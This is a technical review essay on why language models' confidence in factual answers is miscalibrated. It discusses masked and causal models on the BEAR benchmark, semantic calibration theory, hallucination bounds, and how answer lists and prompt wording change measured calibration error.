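Masked training does not make a model overconfident about every gap it fills. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) hid 15% of the tokens in ordinary text and compared RoBERTa-base's confidence with its accuracy at restoring them. The ECE was 3.9 percentage points on Wikipedia text and between 2.7 and 7.5 points on six other collections. With half the tokens hidden, it was still no higher than about 10 points. The same model's calibration error on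 BEAR is 48 points.

This result is strong evidence against masked training itself being the cause of overconfidence. But RoBERTa could still be overconfident about facts, because most of the hidden tokens were ordinary words rather than the names that answer factual questions. Calibration averaged over all words can be good even if the model is badly overconfident about a small share of them.

A lack of training text does not seem to explain why masked models are overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists 16 gigabytes of training text for BERT and 161 for RoBERTa. Yet their calibration errors on BEAR are almost the same. RoBERTa did better when Kissling and colleagues averaged over five wordings, so the extra text may have helped in a way that base confidence does not show.

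**Kind of text and tokenizer.** The most informative pair here is opt-125m and roberta-base. Meta developed both models, and OPT's training data include parts of RoBERTa's. Both models split names into the same tokens because they use GPT-2's vocabulary. Their calibration errors still differ by 0.18, about as much as in the pairs with different tokenizers, so the gap can occur without a difference in tokenizers.

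XLM-RoBERTa, the only multilingual family among the masked models, has the highest calibration errors in the January version, 0.585 and 0.559. Training on many languages may well have increased these errors, but it cannot explain the gap between masked and causal models in the other four pairs, whose masked models were trained on English.

Masked models may be overconfident on BEAR because its short, standalone statements are unlike the longer passages they mostly train on. Short sentences alone probably don't cause this, since RoBERTa's ECE was only 3.0 points on SNLI, a collection of short sentences based on image captions.

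Some templates bias predictions more than others. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text in templates for the relation between a thing and its class. In "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", the model gave the word "science" a probability of 53%, compared with an average of 8% over all the templates for that relation. A model can therefore be fairly confident in an answer that comes from the template rather than the subject.

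Poor templates also reduce accuracy, but they do so for both kinds of model. With the best prompt for each relation, BERT-base's accuracy on MyriadLAMA rises from 11% to 42%, and Llama 3 8B's rises from 34% to 71% with no examples in the prompt. Llama was still underconfident. Templates could explain the gap only if they lowered masked models' accuracy more than their confidence, and neither study tests whether this happens more in masked models than in causal ones.

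Double counting is the best-supported explanation for part of the gap on BEAR, because it follows from the scoring formula and is large enough to account for that part. Some evidence from a single pair of BERT models supports the masking pattern as another cause. The evidence for the other proposed causes is weaker.

### What models trained on the same data could settle

Separating these causes requires masked and causal models that are otherwise the same. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a set, called Ettin, with one masked and one causal model at each of six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models at each size have the same number of layers and are trained on the same text with the same schedule. They differ only in their training task and in whether they can use the words after a position. The smaller models were trained on about 2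 trillion tokens and the largest on about a third of that.

Weller and colleagues did not test calibration on facts. They did test accuracy on trivia questions, where the largest causal model got 29.3% right and its masked counterpart got 7.6%. But the models had to write out their answers, which the masked model did by filling three gaps added at the end of the text, one at a time. That format suits causal models much better, so the result is weak evidence of how many facts each model has stored. On multiple-choice school science questions, the masked model with 400 million parameters scored slightly higher than its causal counterpart, 35.6% against 33.6%.

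Running BEAR on the Ettin pairs would show whether the calibration gap remains when the models are trained on the same data. If it disappeared, the differences between BERT, GPT-2 and the rest would come from their data or training schedules. If it remained, the next step would be to rescore the masked models on the answer alone, using single-token answers. If that closed the gap, it would suggest double counting. Otherwise, the masked models' greater confidence about facts would come from masked training itself or from seeing the words on both sides, and Ettin could not show which because its paired models differ in both. The comparison would still need models of similar accuracy, which might mean pairing a masked model with a causal one of a different size.

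The suite allows one more experiment, because Weller and colleagues also trained each finished causal model further on filling in masked tokens, for up to 50 billion tokens. Such a model gained most of its knowledge from causal training, but researchers can score it the same way as a masked model. If its confidence on BEAR jumped after this short retraining, its earlier training data would be very unlikely to be the cause.

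## If next-word predictions are calibrated, why are factual answers not?

Kissling and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on BEAR were overconfident, including base models such as GPT-2 and OPT, which were trained only to predict the next token. This is puzzling because next-token training rewards calibration.

### How the training objective rewards calibration

The training penalty described earlier is called log loss. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, that token turns out to be the next one only 60% of the time. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the average penalty is

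$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

With a probability of 0.6, the penalty would be about 0.673. No other probability gives a lower penalty, because log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, but calibration requires much less than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for this. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probabilities of these texts by a factor $s$, then rescale everything to sum to one. At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

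$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

Here $\hat{p}(A)$ is the total probability that the model gives to these texts, and $p(A)$ is their share of the training text. If $\hat{p}(A)$ is 0.5 and $p(A)$ is 0.4, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. If training can make this kind of adjustment, it should continue until $\hat{p}(A)$ matches $p(A)$. This is a weaker guarantee than a low ECE because it covers only one threshold.

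The argument that next-word predictions are calibrated is about frequencies in text. It implies calibrated answers about the world only if the questions resemble the training text and the confidence score reflects the probabilities that training adjusted.

### Ordinary words and names

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested next-token calibration on Pythia, a family of eight causal models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Zhu and colleagues cut off 100,000 passages at random positions and checked whether each model's most probable token was the one that came next. The ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and the smallest model was almost as well calibrated as the largest.

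The 1.4-billion-parameter model's ECE dropped very early in training and then stayed low while its accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all the Pythia models scored barely above chance, but the larger ones had lower ECE because their confidence was lower.

The factual test used T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia text with the names of people, places and other entities labelled. The model had to predict the first token of each name. On this test, calibration depended much more on model size and length of training. Versions from the first thousand of the model's 143,000 training steps were almost never right, however confident they were.

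This is only a rough test of factual knowledge, because the token "New" could be the start of New York or New Zealand, and the preceding text may already contain the name. But it shows that good calibration on ordinary text doesn't guarantee good calibration on names.

Names are a small part of text, so a model can be poorly calibrated on them and still appear well calibrated on average. Suppose 2% of tokens begin a name, and the model gives its top choice a probability of 0.7 on these tokens when it should give 0.4. If it is perfectly calibrated everywhere else, its average confidence over all text is only 0.6 percentage points too high. Correcting the error would also barely reduce the training loss, which would fall by about 0.19 on each of these tokens but by less than 0.004 on average over the text.

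### From tokens to meanings

When asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers start with different tokens, so a user can't tell from calibration on single tokens how far to trust the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how training on tokens could still produce calibrated answers.

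They use a function $B$ that sorts everything the model might write into classes with the same meaning. For a question $x$, the probability of class $k$ is the sum over all the texts $z$ in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's answer is the most probable class, and its semantic confidence is the probability of that class. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of its answers with a semantic confidence of 0.7 are right. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate these probabilities by sampling 50 answers to each question. For trivia, a second language model then groups the answers by meaning, so that rewordings of the same answer count together. Zhao and colleagues' test missed such matches, which lowered Llama 3 8B's confidence.

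Now suppose the model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling would reduce the confidence to 0.6. It would also lower the loss by about 0.023 per question, the same saving as in the single-token example. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. (The corrections they consider depend only on the model's confidence.)

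The argument then assumes that pretraining should already have found any correction that is easy to learn and would lower the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the loss starts to rise, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

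How easily a model can learn a correction depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to estimate from the question alone how likely it is to give one. That should be easy when the question asks for a capital city, but it is much harder for a mathematical problem whose answer depends on several steps of working.

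The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration under these conditions:

- The model's training used only log loss.
- The questions resemble its training text.
- The model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with five worked examples in each prompt. Nearly all the base models, including some with less than 1 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

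Base models that wrote out their reasoning were poorly calibrated on mathematics, as predicted, but they were underconfident. On school maths problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right, yet many of its samples gave a different one. (Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.)

In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether five Qwen2.5 base models could predict their own answers to school maths problems. They trained small add-ons to the models to produce the distribution of each model's answers directly from the question. The models that could be trained to do this best were also the best calibrated. This is good support for the theory, though it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

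Pretraining can give causal models calibrated confidence in short factual answers. BEAR measures confidence differently, by scoring one fixed name for each answer in a bare template with no worked examples, then rescaling the probabilities over the list of answers. The names and templates can make confidence miscalibrated even before the rescaling, which has its own effects.

### One answer with many names

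*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when an answer's probability is split between several names. One of its questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because it is a rare phrase, so the model can pick "puddle" instead.

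Another of their examples asks for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada", but it preferred "Canada" to "U.S. of A." These invented probabilities show how that can happen:

| What the model might write | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.60 |
| USA | 0.28 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.02 |
| Canada | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The semantic confidence in the correct answer is 0.90. If the options are "USA" and "Canada", the model chooses correctly with a confidence of 0.28/0.33, or 0.85. If they are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", it chooses Canada with a confidence of 0.05/0.07, or 0.71. The wording of the options can therefore make a model look confident in the wrong country even when it assigns high probability to the right one.

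Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation on COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They scored the event after each option, instead of each option after the event. The scored text was then the same for both options, so an option's rare wording could no longer lower its score. All the scoring methods did well in this version.

One method for ordinary use divides each option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "because". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier science test. The result is also a ratio rather than a probability, so it can rank answers but can't serve directly as a confidence.

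Competition between names can't change which option wins if the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023). However, the confidence can still be wrong. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.25 lies outside the list. The first option wins even if the whole 0.25 belongs to other names for the second. But its confidence is 0.73 when normalized over the list, while its semantic confidence could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80.

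BEAR lists each answer under a single name, so a country with several common names may lose probability relative to a country with only one. It is unclear how much of the measured overconfidence comes from this.

### What the template favours

A template can favour an answer before the model has any information about the subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested this in masked models by hiding the subject as well as the answer, as Yoshikawa and Okazaki later did, and comparing the model's predictions for the answer with those for real subjects. In most relations the two were strongly correlated, which means that much of the prediction came from the template and the subject had only a moderate influence.

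This leaning may be accurate for text like the training data. Suppose 40% of the birthplaces in a model's training text are London. If the model has no information about a person, it should give London a probability of 0.4, which would be perfectly calibrated on similar text. On a test with ten possible answers, each correct equally often, London would be right only 10% of the time.

BEAR balances its answers in this way within each relation, which makes the test unlike the text that models learn from. Some of the overconfidence on BEAR may come from this mismatch. Such overconfidence would be a problem for anyone who uses the model's scores on similarly balanced questions, but it would not mean that pretraining had failed to calibrate the model.

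### Familiar names and obscure facts

The subject's name can suggest an answer too. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) mentions earlier research that attributes some of the models' success on factual probes to names that make the answer easy to guess. Llama 2 13B's wrong guess that Kazım Ayvaz died in Turkey may also have come from his name. A Turkish name is evidence for that answer, but to be calibrated, the model needs to have learned how often such evidence misleads.

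Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked at whether wrong answers tend to be familiar ones. They asked six chat models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

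Depending on the type of question, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct one. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For instance, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

The tendency for wrong answers to be more popular than correct ones was strongest for birthplaces, where the median popularity was 186 for the wrong cities and 75 for the correct ones. For films, the wrong directors were less popular than the correct ones, with medians of 5 and 21. So the general claim that wrong answers tend to be more popular is too strong, at least for ChatGPT's answers about films.

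Familiarity was also related to confidence, which Ni and colleagues measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with the number of articles in which the answer and the subject both appeared. After controlling for the popularity of each, the rank correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. For the other models, it was between 0.14 and 0.46 on film and song questions. It was close to zero for birthplaces, perhaps because players and their home towns rarely appear in the same article.

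The study can't show that familiarity causes overconfidence. The models had all received further training as assistants, so the pattern may not come from pretraining alone. The confidence score is also inflated for long names, because their later tokens are easy to predict.

In a more informative follow-up test, the same researchers trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right. With the model's confidence as its only input, the network reached an AUROC of 0.840. Adding the number of shared articles raised this to 0.877, although ECE stayed at about 0.05. The models' confidence therefore left out some information about how well documented a fact is.

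A model can miss such information and still be calibrated overall. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.8. Of these, 900 are about well-documented facts and 84% of them are right, while 100 are about obscure facts and only 44% are right. The total is 800 right answers, which matches the confidence of 0.8, but the model is overconfident by 36 percentage points on the obscure facts. A correction based on confidence alone can't fix this, because both groups have the same confidence.

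### Why a calibrated model still produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must still produce false statements at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. The proof assumes that false statements of this kind far outnumber true ones and that, given the training text, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another.

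The rate depends on how many of the facts appear only once:

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{\text{statements in training}} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A classic estimate dating back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once to predict how often new ones will appear. By this estimate, about 20% of future birthday statements will give a birthday missing from the training text.

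A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that were not in its training data. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates. If it writes 1,000 birthday statements, about 200 will be new, and on average fewer than one of those will be true.

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only statements from its training text. It would then assign no probability to the 20% of statements that are new, so its miscalibration would be at least 0.2 and the bound would drop to zero. Calibration in this theorem means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text, whereas ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy.

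Kalai and Vempala stress that the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times or that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". A model that always gave this reply would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless and badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

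A model can also make false statements without being overconfident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The disagreement suggests that a confidence score based on sampling would be low, as it should be. But someone who saw only one reply would see a date with no sign of doubt.

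More training text may not help much, because it also brings in more rare facts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a simplified model of text to calculate how fast the share of items seen once should shrink as data grows. With ten times as much data, the share would fall by only about a fifth for a collection of stories, but by more than half for computer code, where rare items are less common. These figures are for tokens, and the researchers can only suggest that ideas and facts follow the same pattern.

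Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem's prediction with simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed well below that share, which the bound allows because miscalibration also rose.

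They then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This increased miscalibration but cut the rate of false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed roughly the same, although it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training. The method is less reliable for causal models. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end increased the rate of false statements, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

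## Does the choice of answer options change the result?

BEAR uses the list of answers only in the softmax, not in the model's input. The softmax scales the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers by the same factor so that they sum to one. A model's confidence in an answer therefore depends on which other answers are listed.

### Changing the Uganda list

In the earlier example with four capitals, the model's confidence in Kampala was 0.65. The same scores give these results with other lists:

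| Candidates on the list | Top answer | Base confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala, Bandar Seri Begawan, Thimphu, Buenos Aires | Kampala | 0.65 |
| Kampala, Bandar Seri Begawan | Kampala | 0.71 |
| Kampala, Thimphu | Kampala | 0.90 |
| Kampala, Buenos Aires | Kampala | 0.97 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan, Thimphu, Buenos Aires | Bandar Seri Begawan | 0.75 |
| The original four and 56 more capitals scoring −9.8 each | Kampala | 0.33 |

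Removing two wrong options always raises the model's confidence in Kampala, the correct answer, but the increase is small unless one of them is Bandar Seri Begawan, the strongest rival. When Kampala is missing from the list, the model has a confidence of 0.75 in Bandar Seri Begawan. BEAR always includes the correct answer, but someone who writes their own list might leave it out. The last row has 60 options, as in BEAR's one-to-one relations. The model gives each added capital a very low probability, but together they halve its confidence in Kampala.

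### Random wrong options and hard ones

Shortening the list of answer options does not by itself make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on each of 100 questions, and A is correct on 50 of them, B on 30 and C on 20. A tester then removes one of the two wrong answers from each question at random. This leaves A and B as the options on 40 questions, and A is correct on 25 of them, or 62.5%. The softmax over these two options gives A a confidence of 0.5/0.8, which is also 62.5%. Confidence matches accuracy for the other two pairs as well. Overall, the model gets 65 questions right with an average confidence of 65%.

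If the tester instead always keeps the wrong answer to which the model gives the higher probability, A is on every list. The model chooses A every time and is right 50 times out of 100, but its average confidence is 64%. It is overconfident by 14 percentage points, although its original probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

In real tests, models choose some wrong options more often than others. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Their statistical method takes into account which wrong option a model chose, and it predicted answers held back from the analysis better than methods that record only whether each answer was right.

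### From a few options to sixty

Kissling and colleagues tested how the number of answer options affects results on BEAR's one-to-one relations. For each number, they drew three random subsets of the 60 options, always including the correct one, and averaged the results.

Accuracy and confidence both fell as the lists of answer options grew. In small causal models, confidence fell faster, which reduced the calibration error. The effect was weaker in larger causal models and in masked ones. For bert-base-cased, the January version reports that accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the error rose at first. The errors levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

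The subsets were random, so a model with correct probabilities would have had no calibration error at any list length, apart from noise. The errors on short lists therefore reflect real faults in the scores, but the length affects how large those faults appear.

Kissling and colleagues conclude that robust estimates of calibration need a fairly large number of answer options, which requires more computation. But an estimate that is stable for long lists may not be right for short ones, so someone who plans to give a model four options needs to know its calibration error with four.

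### Four options on Wiki-FACTOR

Kissling and colleagues also used Wiki-FACTOR, a test with 2,994 questions and four options each. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues built it from Wikipedia articles in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). The model receives the beginning of an article and has to pick the true next sentence. OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote the three wrong options by slightly altering the true sentence. In one example, a wrong option changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987.

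The wrong options are harder to reject than random ones. Muhlgay and colleagues discarded any false sentence whose average score per token from the smallest GPT-2 was more than 0.2 below that of the true sentence. They set no upper limit, so a false sentence could stay even if it scored higher than the true one.

The ten causal models from the January version had an average ACE of 0.475 on Wiki-FACTOR, compared with 0.213 on BEAR. Kissling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of options. As a check, they cut BEAR's one-to-one lists to five options and found almost the same relationship between accuracy and ACE as on Wiki-FACTOR. Two models have published figures for all three settings:

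| Model | Test | Options | Accuracy | ACE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | All of BEAR | 5 to 60 | 12.8% | 0.295 | 42% |
| gpt2 | BEAR, one-to-one relations | 5 | 37.5% | 0.448 | 82% |
| gpt2 | Wiki-FACTOR | 4 | 27.0% | 0.528 | 80% |
| gpt2-large | All of BEAR | 5 to 60 | 21.5% | 0.236 | 45% |
| gpt2-large | BEAR, one-to-one relations | 5 | 49.0% | 0.330 | 82% |
| gpt2-large | Wiki-FACTOR | 4 | 35.7% | 0.448 | 81% |

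(The text of the January version gives gpt2's 37.5% as its Wiki-FACTOR accuracy. The table in the same paper has 27.0%, so the text appears to have swapped the two tests.)

With five options instead of the full lists, implied confidence nearly doubles and accuracy rises by about 25 points, so the error grows. Between five-option BEAR and Wiki-FACTOR, confidence hardly changes, but accuracy drops by more than 10 points even though Wiki-FACTOR has one fewer option, likely because its wrong options are harder to rule out. The shorter list accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase in error for gpt2 and less than half for gpt2-large. These shares are rough because the three settings also use different facts.

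The match between the two tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. On Wiki-FACTOR, the eight GPT-2 and OPT models have implied confidences of 80% to 82%, while their accuracies range from 27% to 49%. Because confidence is nearly constant, the link between accuracy and calibration error is again mostly arithmetic. Any other test on which the models were about 80% confident would show the same relationship, whatever the reason.

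Some of the measured error comes from faulty questions. Muhlgay and colleagues checked 414 of the altered sentences by hand and found that 97.6% were false. If the exceptions occur independently, about 7% of the questions have at least one option marked wrong that is not false.

### Two anomalies in the Wiki-FACTOR results

Gemma-7b, the most accurate of the ten models on BEAR, gets only 16.5% of the Wiki-FACTOR questions right, while random guessing would get 25%. With almost 3,000 questions, chance can't explain this gap, and the smaller gemma-2b scores 40.2%. The most likely cause is an error in running or scoring the model. Its ACE of 0.740 also raises the ten-model average, which would be 0.446 without gemma-7b.

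The other anomaly concerns margin confidence, the gap between the top two probabilities. On Wiki-FACTOR, it improves on base confidence for the ten older models, though only by 0.03 on average, and is worse for all six newer models added in the October revision. Kissling and colleagues' statement that it consistently improves on base confidence is therefore true only of the older models.

With the same four options, the newer models have an average ACE of about 0.20 using base confidence, less than half that of the older models. They also seem to be underconfident, which would explain the result for margin confidence. A short list of answer options therefore doesn't always produce severe overconfidence.

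### When the model can read the options

Most multiple-choice tests of chat models include the answer options in the prompt, so the options can change the model's original probabilities as well as how researchers rescale them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo questions with four, three or two options and found no clear effect on its ECE:

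| Questions | 4 options | 3 options | 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-MI (maternal and infant health) | 0.426 | 0.329 | 0.414 |
| M3KE (Chinese exams) | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.427 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.492 | 0.382 | 0.280 |
| MATH (simple generated problems) | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.257 |

Kissling and colleagues say their finding contradicts this one, and note that Li and colleagues tried no more than four options. But the experiments differ in more than the number of options. Li and colleagues computed confidence from the answers the model gave when asked repeatedly, so if it always gave the same answer, its confidence was 1, however many options there were.

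The researchers also always put the correct answer last, so removing options moved it from fourth place to third or second. GPT-3.5-turbo is sensitive to the position of options. In a separate test on CARE-MI, 41% of its wrong choices were the first option, and this rose to 83% after the researchers swapped the first two options.

The ECE values are also noisy. Li and colleagues used 100 bins for about 300 questions per dataset. If the confidences were spread evenly, each bin would hold about three answers, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.19. Their results are therefore at most weak evidence against an effect of list length.

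Adding options can also greatly improve calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had nine chat models state their confidence with and without a list of one right and three wrong answers. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, the list reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.450 to 0.037, but on TriviaQA it slightly raised the ECE of the two largest models. This may be because a list helps most on hard questions, where a model can recognise an answer it would not have produced. Its accuracy would then rise toward its already high confidence.

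Alternative answers may also make a model less suggestible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that an uncertain model may rely on whatever the question contains. If asked how confident it is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, it may treat the date in the question as evidence. To counter this, they use alternative answers that the model generates itself.

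But distracting text can also change a model's answer from correct to wrong. *CaliDist* (2026) notes that plausible but irrelevant information often changes models' predictions, and uses the size of these changes to adjust the models' confidence.

Long lists of choices in the prompt may also cause problems. *Self-Ensemble* reports that with many choices, models are underconfident when they are right and overconfident when they are wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.7 is below 1 on the answers it gets right and above 0 on those it gets wrong. The pattern is a fault only if better confidence scores could separate right answers from wrong ones. *Self-Ensemble* proposes splitting the choices into smaller groups and combining the model's predictions across them.

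### Tests that make every answer equally common

The choice of questions can create overconfidence even when the answer options stay the same. As the earlier birthplace example showed, this can happen when a test makes every answer equally common, as BEAR does within each relation. Suppose 90% of the people mentioned in ordinary text speak English and the rest speak French. A model with no information about a person should answer "English" with a confidence of 0.9. On a test with equal numbers of English and French speakers, it would be right only half the time, so it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

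If researchers know how common each answer is in ordinary text, they can correct for the balancing. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ the answer's usual frequency. The probability suited to a balanced test is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i/\pi_i}{\sum_j p_j/\pi_j}$$

For the unknown person, this gives 0.5 for each language. If a name raises the model's probability for English to 0.99, the corrected value is 0.92, because the name still provides evidence.

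Applying this correction to BEAR would show how much of the measured overconfidence comes from balancing. The answers' usual frequencies are hard to know, but a model's average probability for each answer across a relation could serve as an estimate. Kissling and colleagues did not try such a correction.

A random sample from Wikidata would not solve the problem, because Wikidata has its own imbalances, such as the many Antarctic islands in LAMA's continent questions. A model that always gave Antarctica a confidence of 0.72 could be well calibrated on those questions but would be badly overconfident about the places people usually ask about.

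### Tests that select difficult questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting made a similar argument about people in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991). They proposed that people use cues to answer questions such as which of two cities is larger. One cue is whether a city has a team in the top football league. Suppose the city with such a team is larger in 80% of pairs. A confidence of 80% is then correct for random pairs but too high on a quiz whose author favors pairs in which the smaller city has the team. In their experiments, people were overconfident on selected general-knowledge questions, but their average confidence was close to their accuracy on pairs from a random sample of large German cities.

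BEAR filters out names that reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch", which may have an effect like that of the surprising quiz. A product whose name suggests the wrong company would pass this filter, so for a model that relies on product names, the filter removes easy successes and keeps the failures. BERT was very accurate on LAMA's manufacturer questions and much less accurate on BEAR's, but Wiland and colleagues did not measure whether its confidence also fell. Their preference for well-known subjects probably has the opposite effect, because it makes the questions easier than a random sample would be.

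Selecting questions that models have answered wrongly has a stronger effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 0.8 confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a benchmark of those 200 questions, its accuracy would be zero and its confidence still 0.8. A different model with the same confidence might get half of them right, which would make it look overconfident by 30 points even if it was perfectly calibrated on the original 1,000.

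OpenAI selected SimpleQA's questions adversarially, favoring those that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, and Chhikara also describes the test as deliberately hard. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, probably shares some of GPT-4's mistakes, so its ECE of 0.450 without answer options may overstate how overconfident it is on ordinary factual questions. Measuring this effect would require testing GPT-4o on the questions OpenAI rejected as well as those it kept.

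## Does rewording the statement give a better confidence score?

Changing the template can change a model's answer even when the fact and the candidates stay the same. Kissling and colleagues use this to measure confidence, because an answer that a model gives to all five wordings of a question is more likely to be right than one it gives to a single wording. Their best measure of this kind has a lower Brier score than base confidence, the top probability from a single template. But part of the gain comes from counting only the answer, out of the five, that the model was least confident about.

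### How often the answer changes

Switching templates barely changes a model's overall accuracy on BEAR, but it can change accuracy on a single relation far more. For capital cities, Wiland and colleagues found that the accuracy of bert-base-cased fell by about 80% when they switched from "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". As printed, the country belongs in [X] in the first template and in [Y] in the second, so one of them may have produced faulty sentences such as "Kampala has its governmental seat in Uganda". This could explain part of the drop, although the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

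Individual answers also change much more often than you would expect from the overall accuracy. In the January version of Kissling and colleagues' paper, all five templates gave the same answer for only about 40% of the facts with gemma-7b, 30% with opt-6.7b and 16% with gpt2-xl. Accuracy can stay the same because a new template gains about as many right answers as it loses.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that variation across paraphrased prompts comes from the evaluation method rather than from inconsistent models. When another language model graded the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of their accuracy across prompts was only 1 to 2 percentage points. The objection is fair for tests that compare written answers letter by letter. It is weaker against the agreement figures on BEAR, where the model picks from a fixed list, so different picks are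 different answers. A model's accuracy can also stay steady across prompts while its answers to individual questions change.

Confidence seems fairly steady as long as the answer doesn't change. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidence only across prompts that led to answers with the same meaning. The probability of the written answer had an average standard deviation of about 0.05 across those prompts on two sets of questions. This was a mild test because only the instruction changed, whereas a new BEAR template rewrites the whole statement.

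### From five answers to one score

BEAR comes with three templates per relation, and Kissling and colleagues had ChatGPT write two more. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the candidates with each template, which gives five answers, each with its own base confidence.
2. Keep the answer with the lowest base confidence.
3. Compute a score for that answer from all five results.

The procedure takes about five times as much computation as base confidence, or roughly 13 million token scores for the smallest GPT-2.

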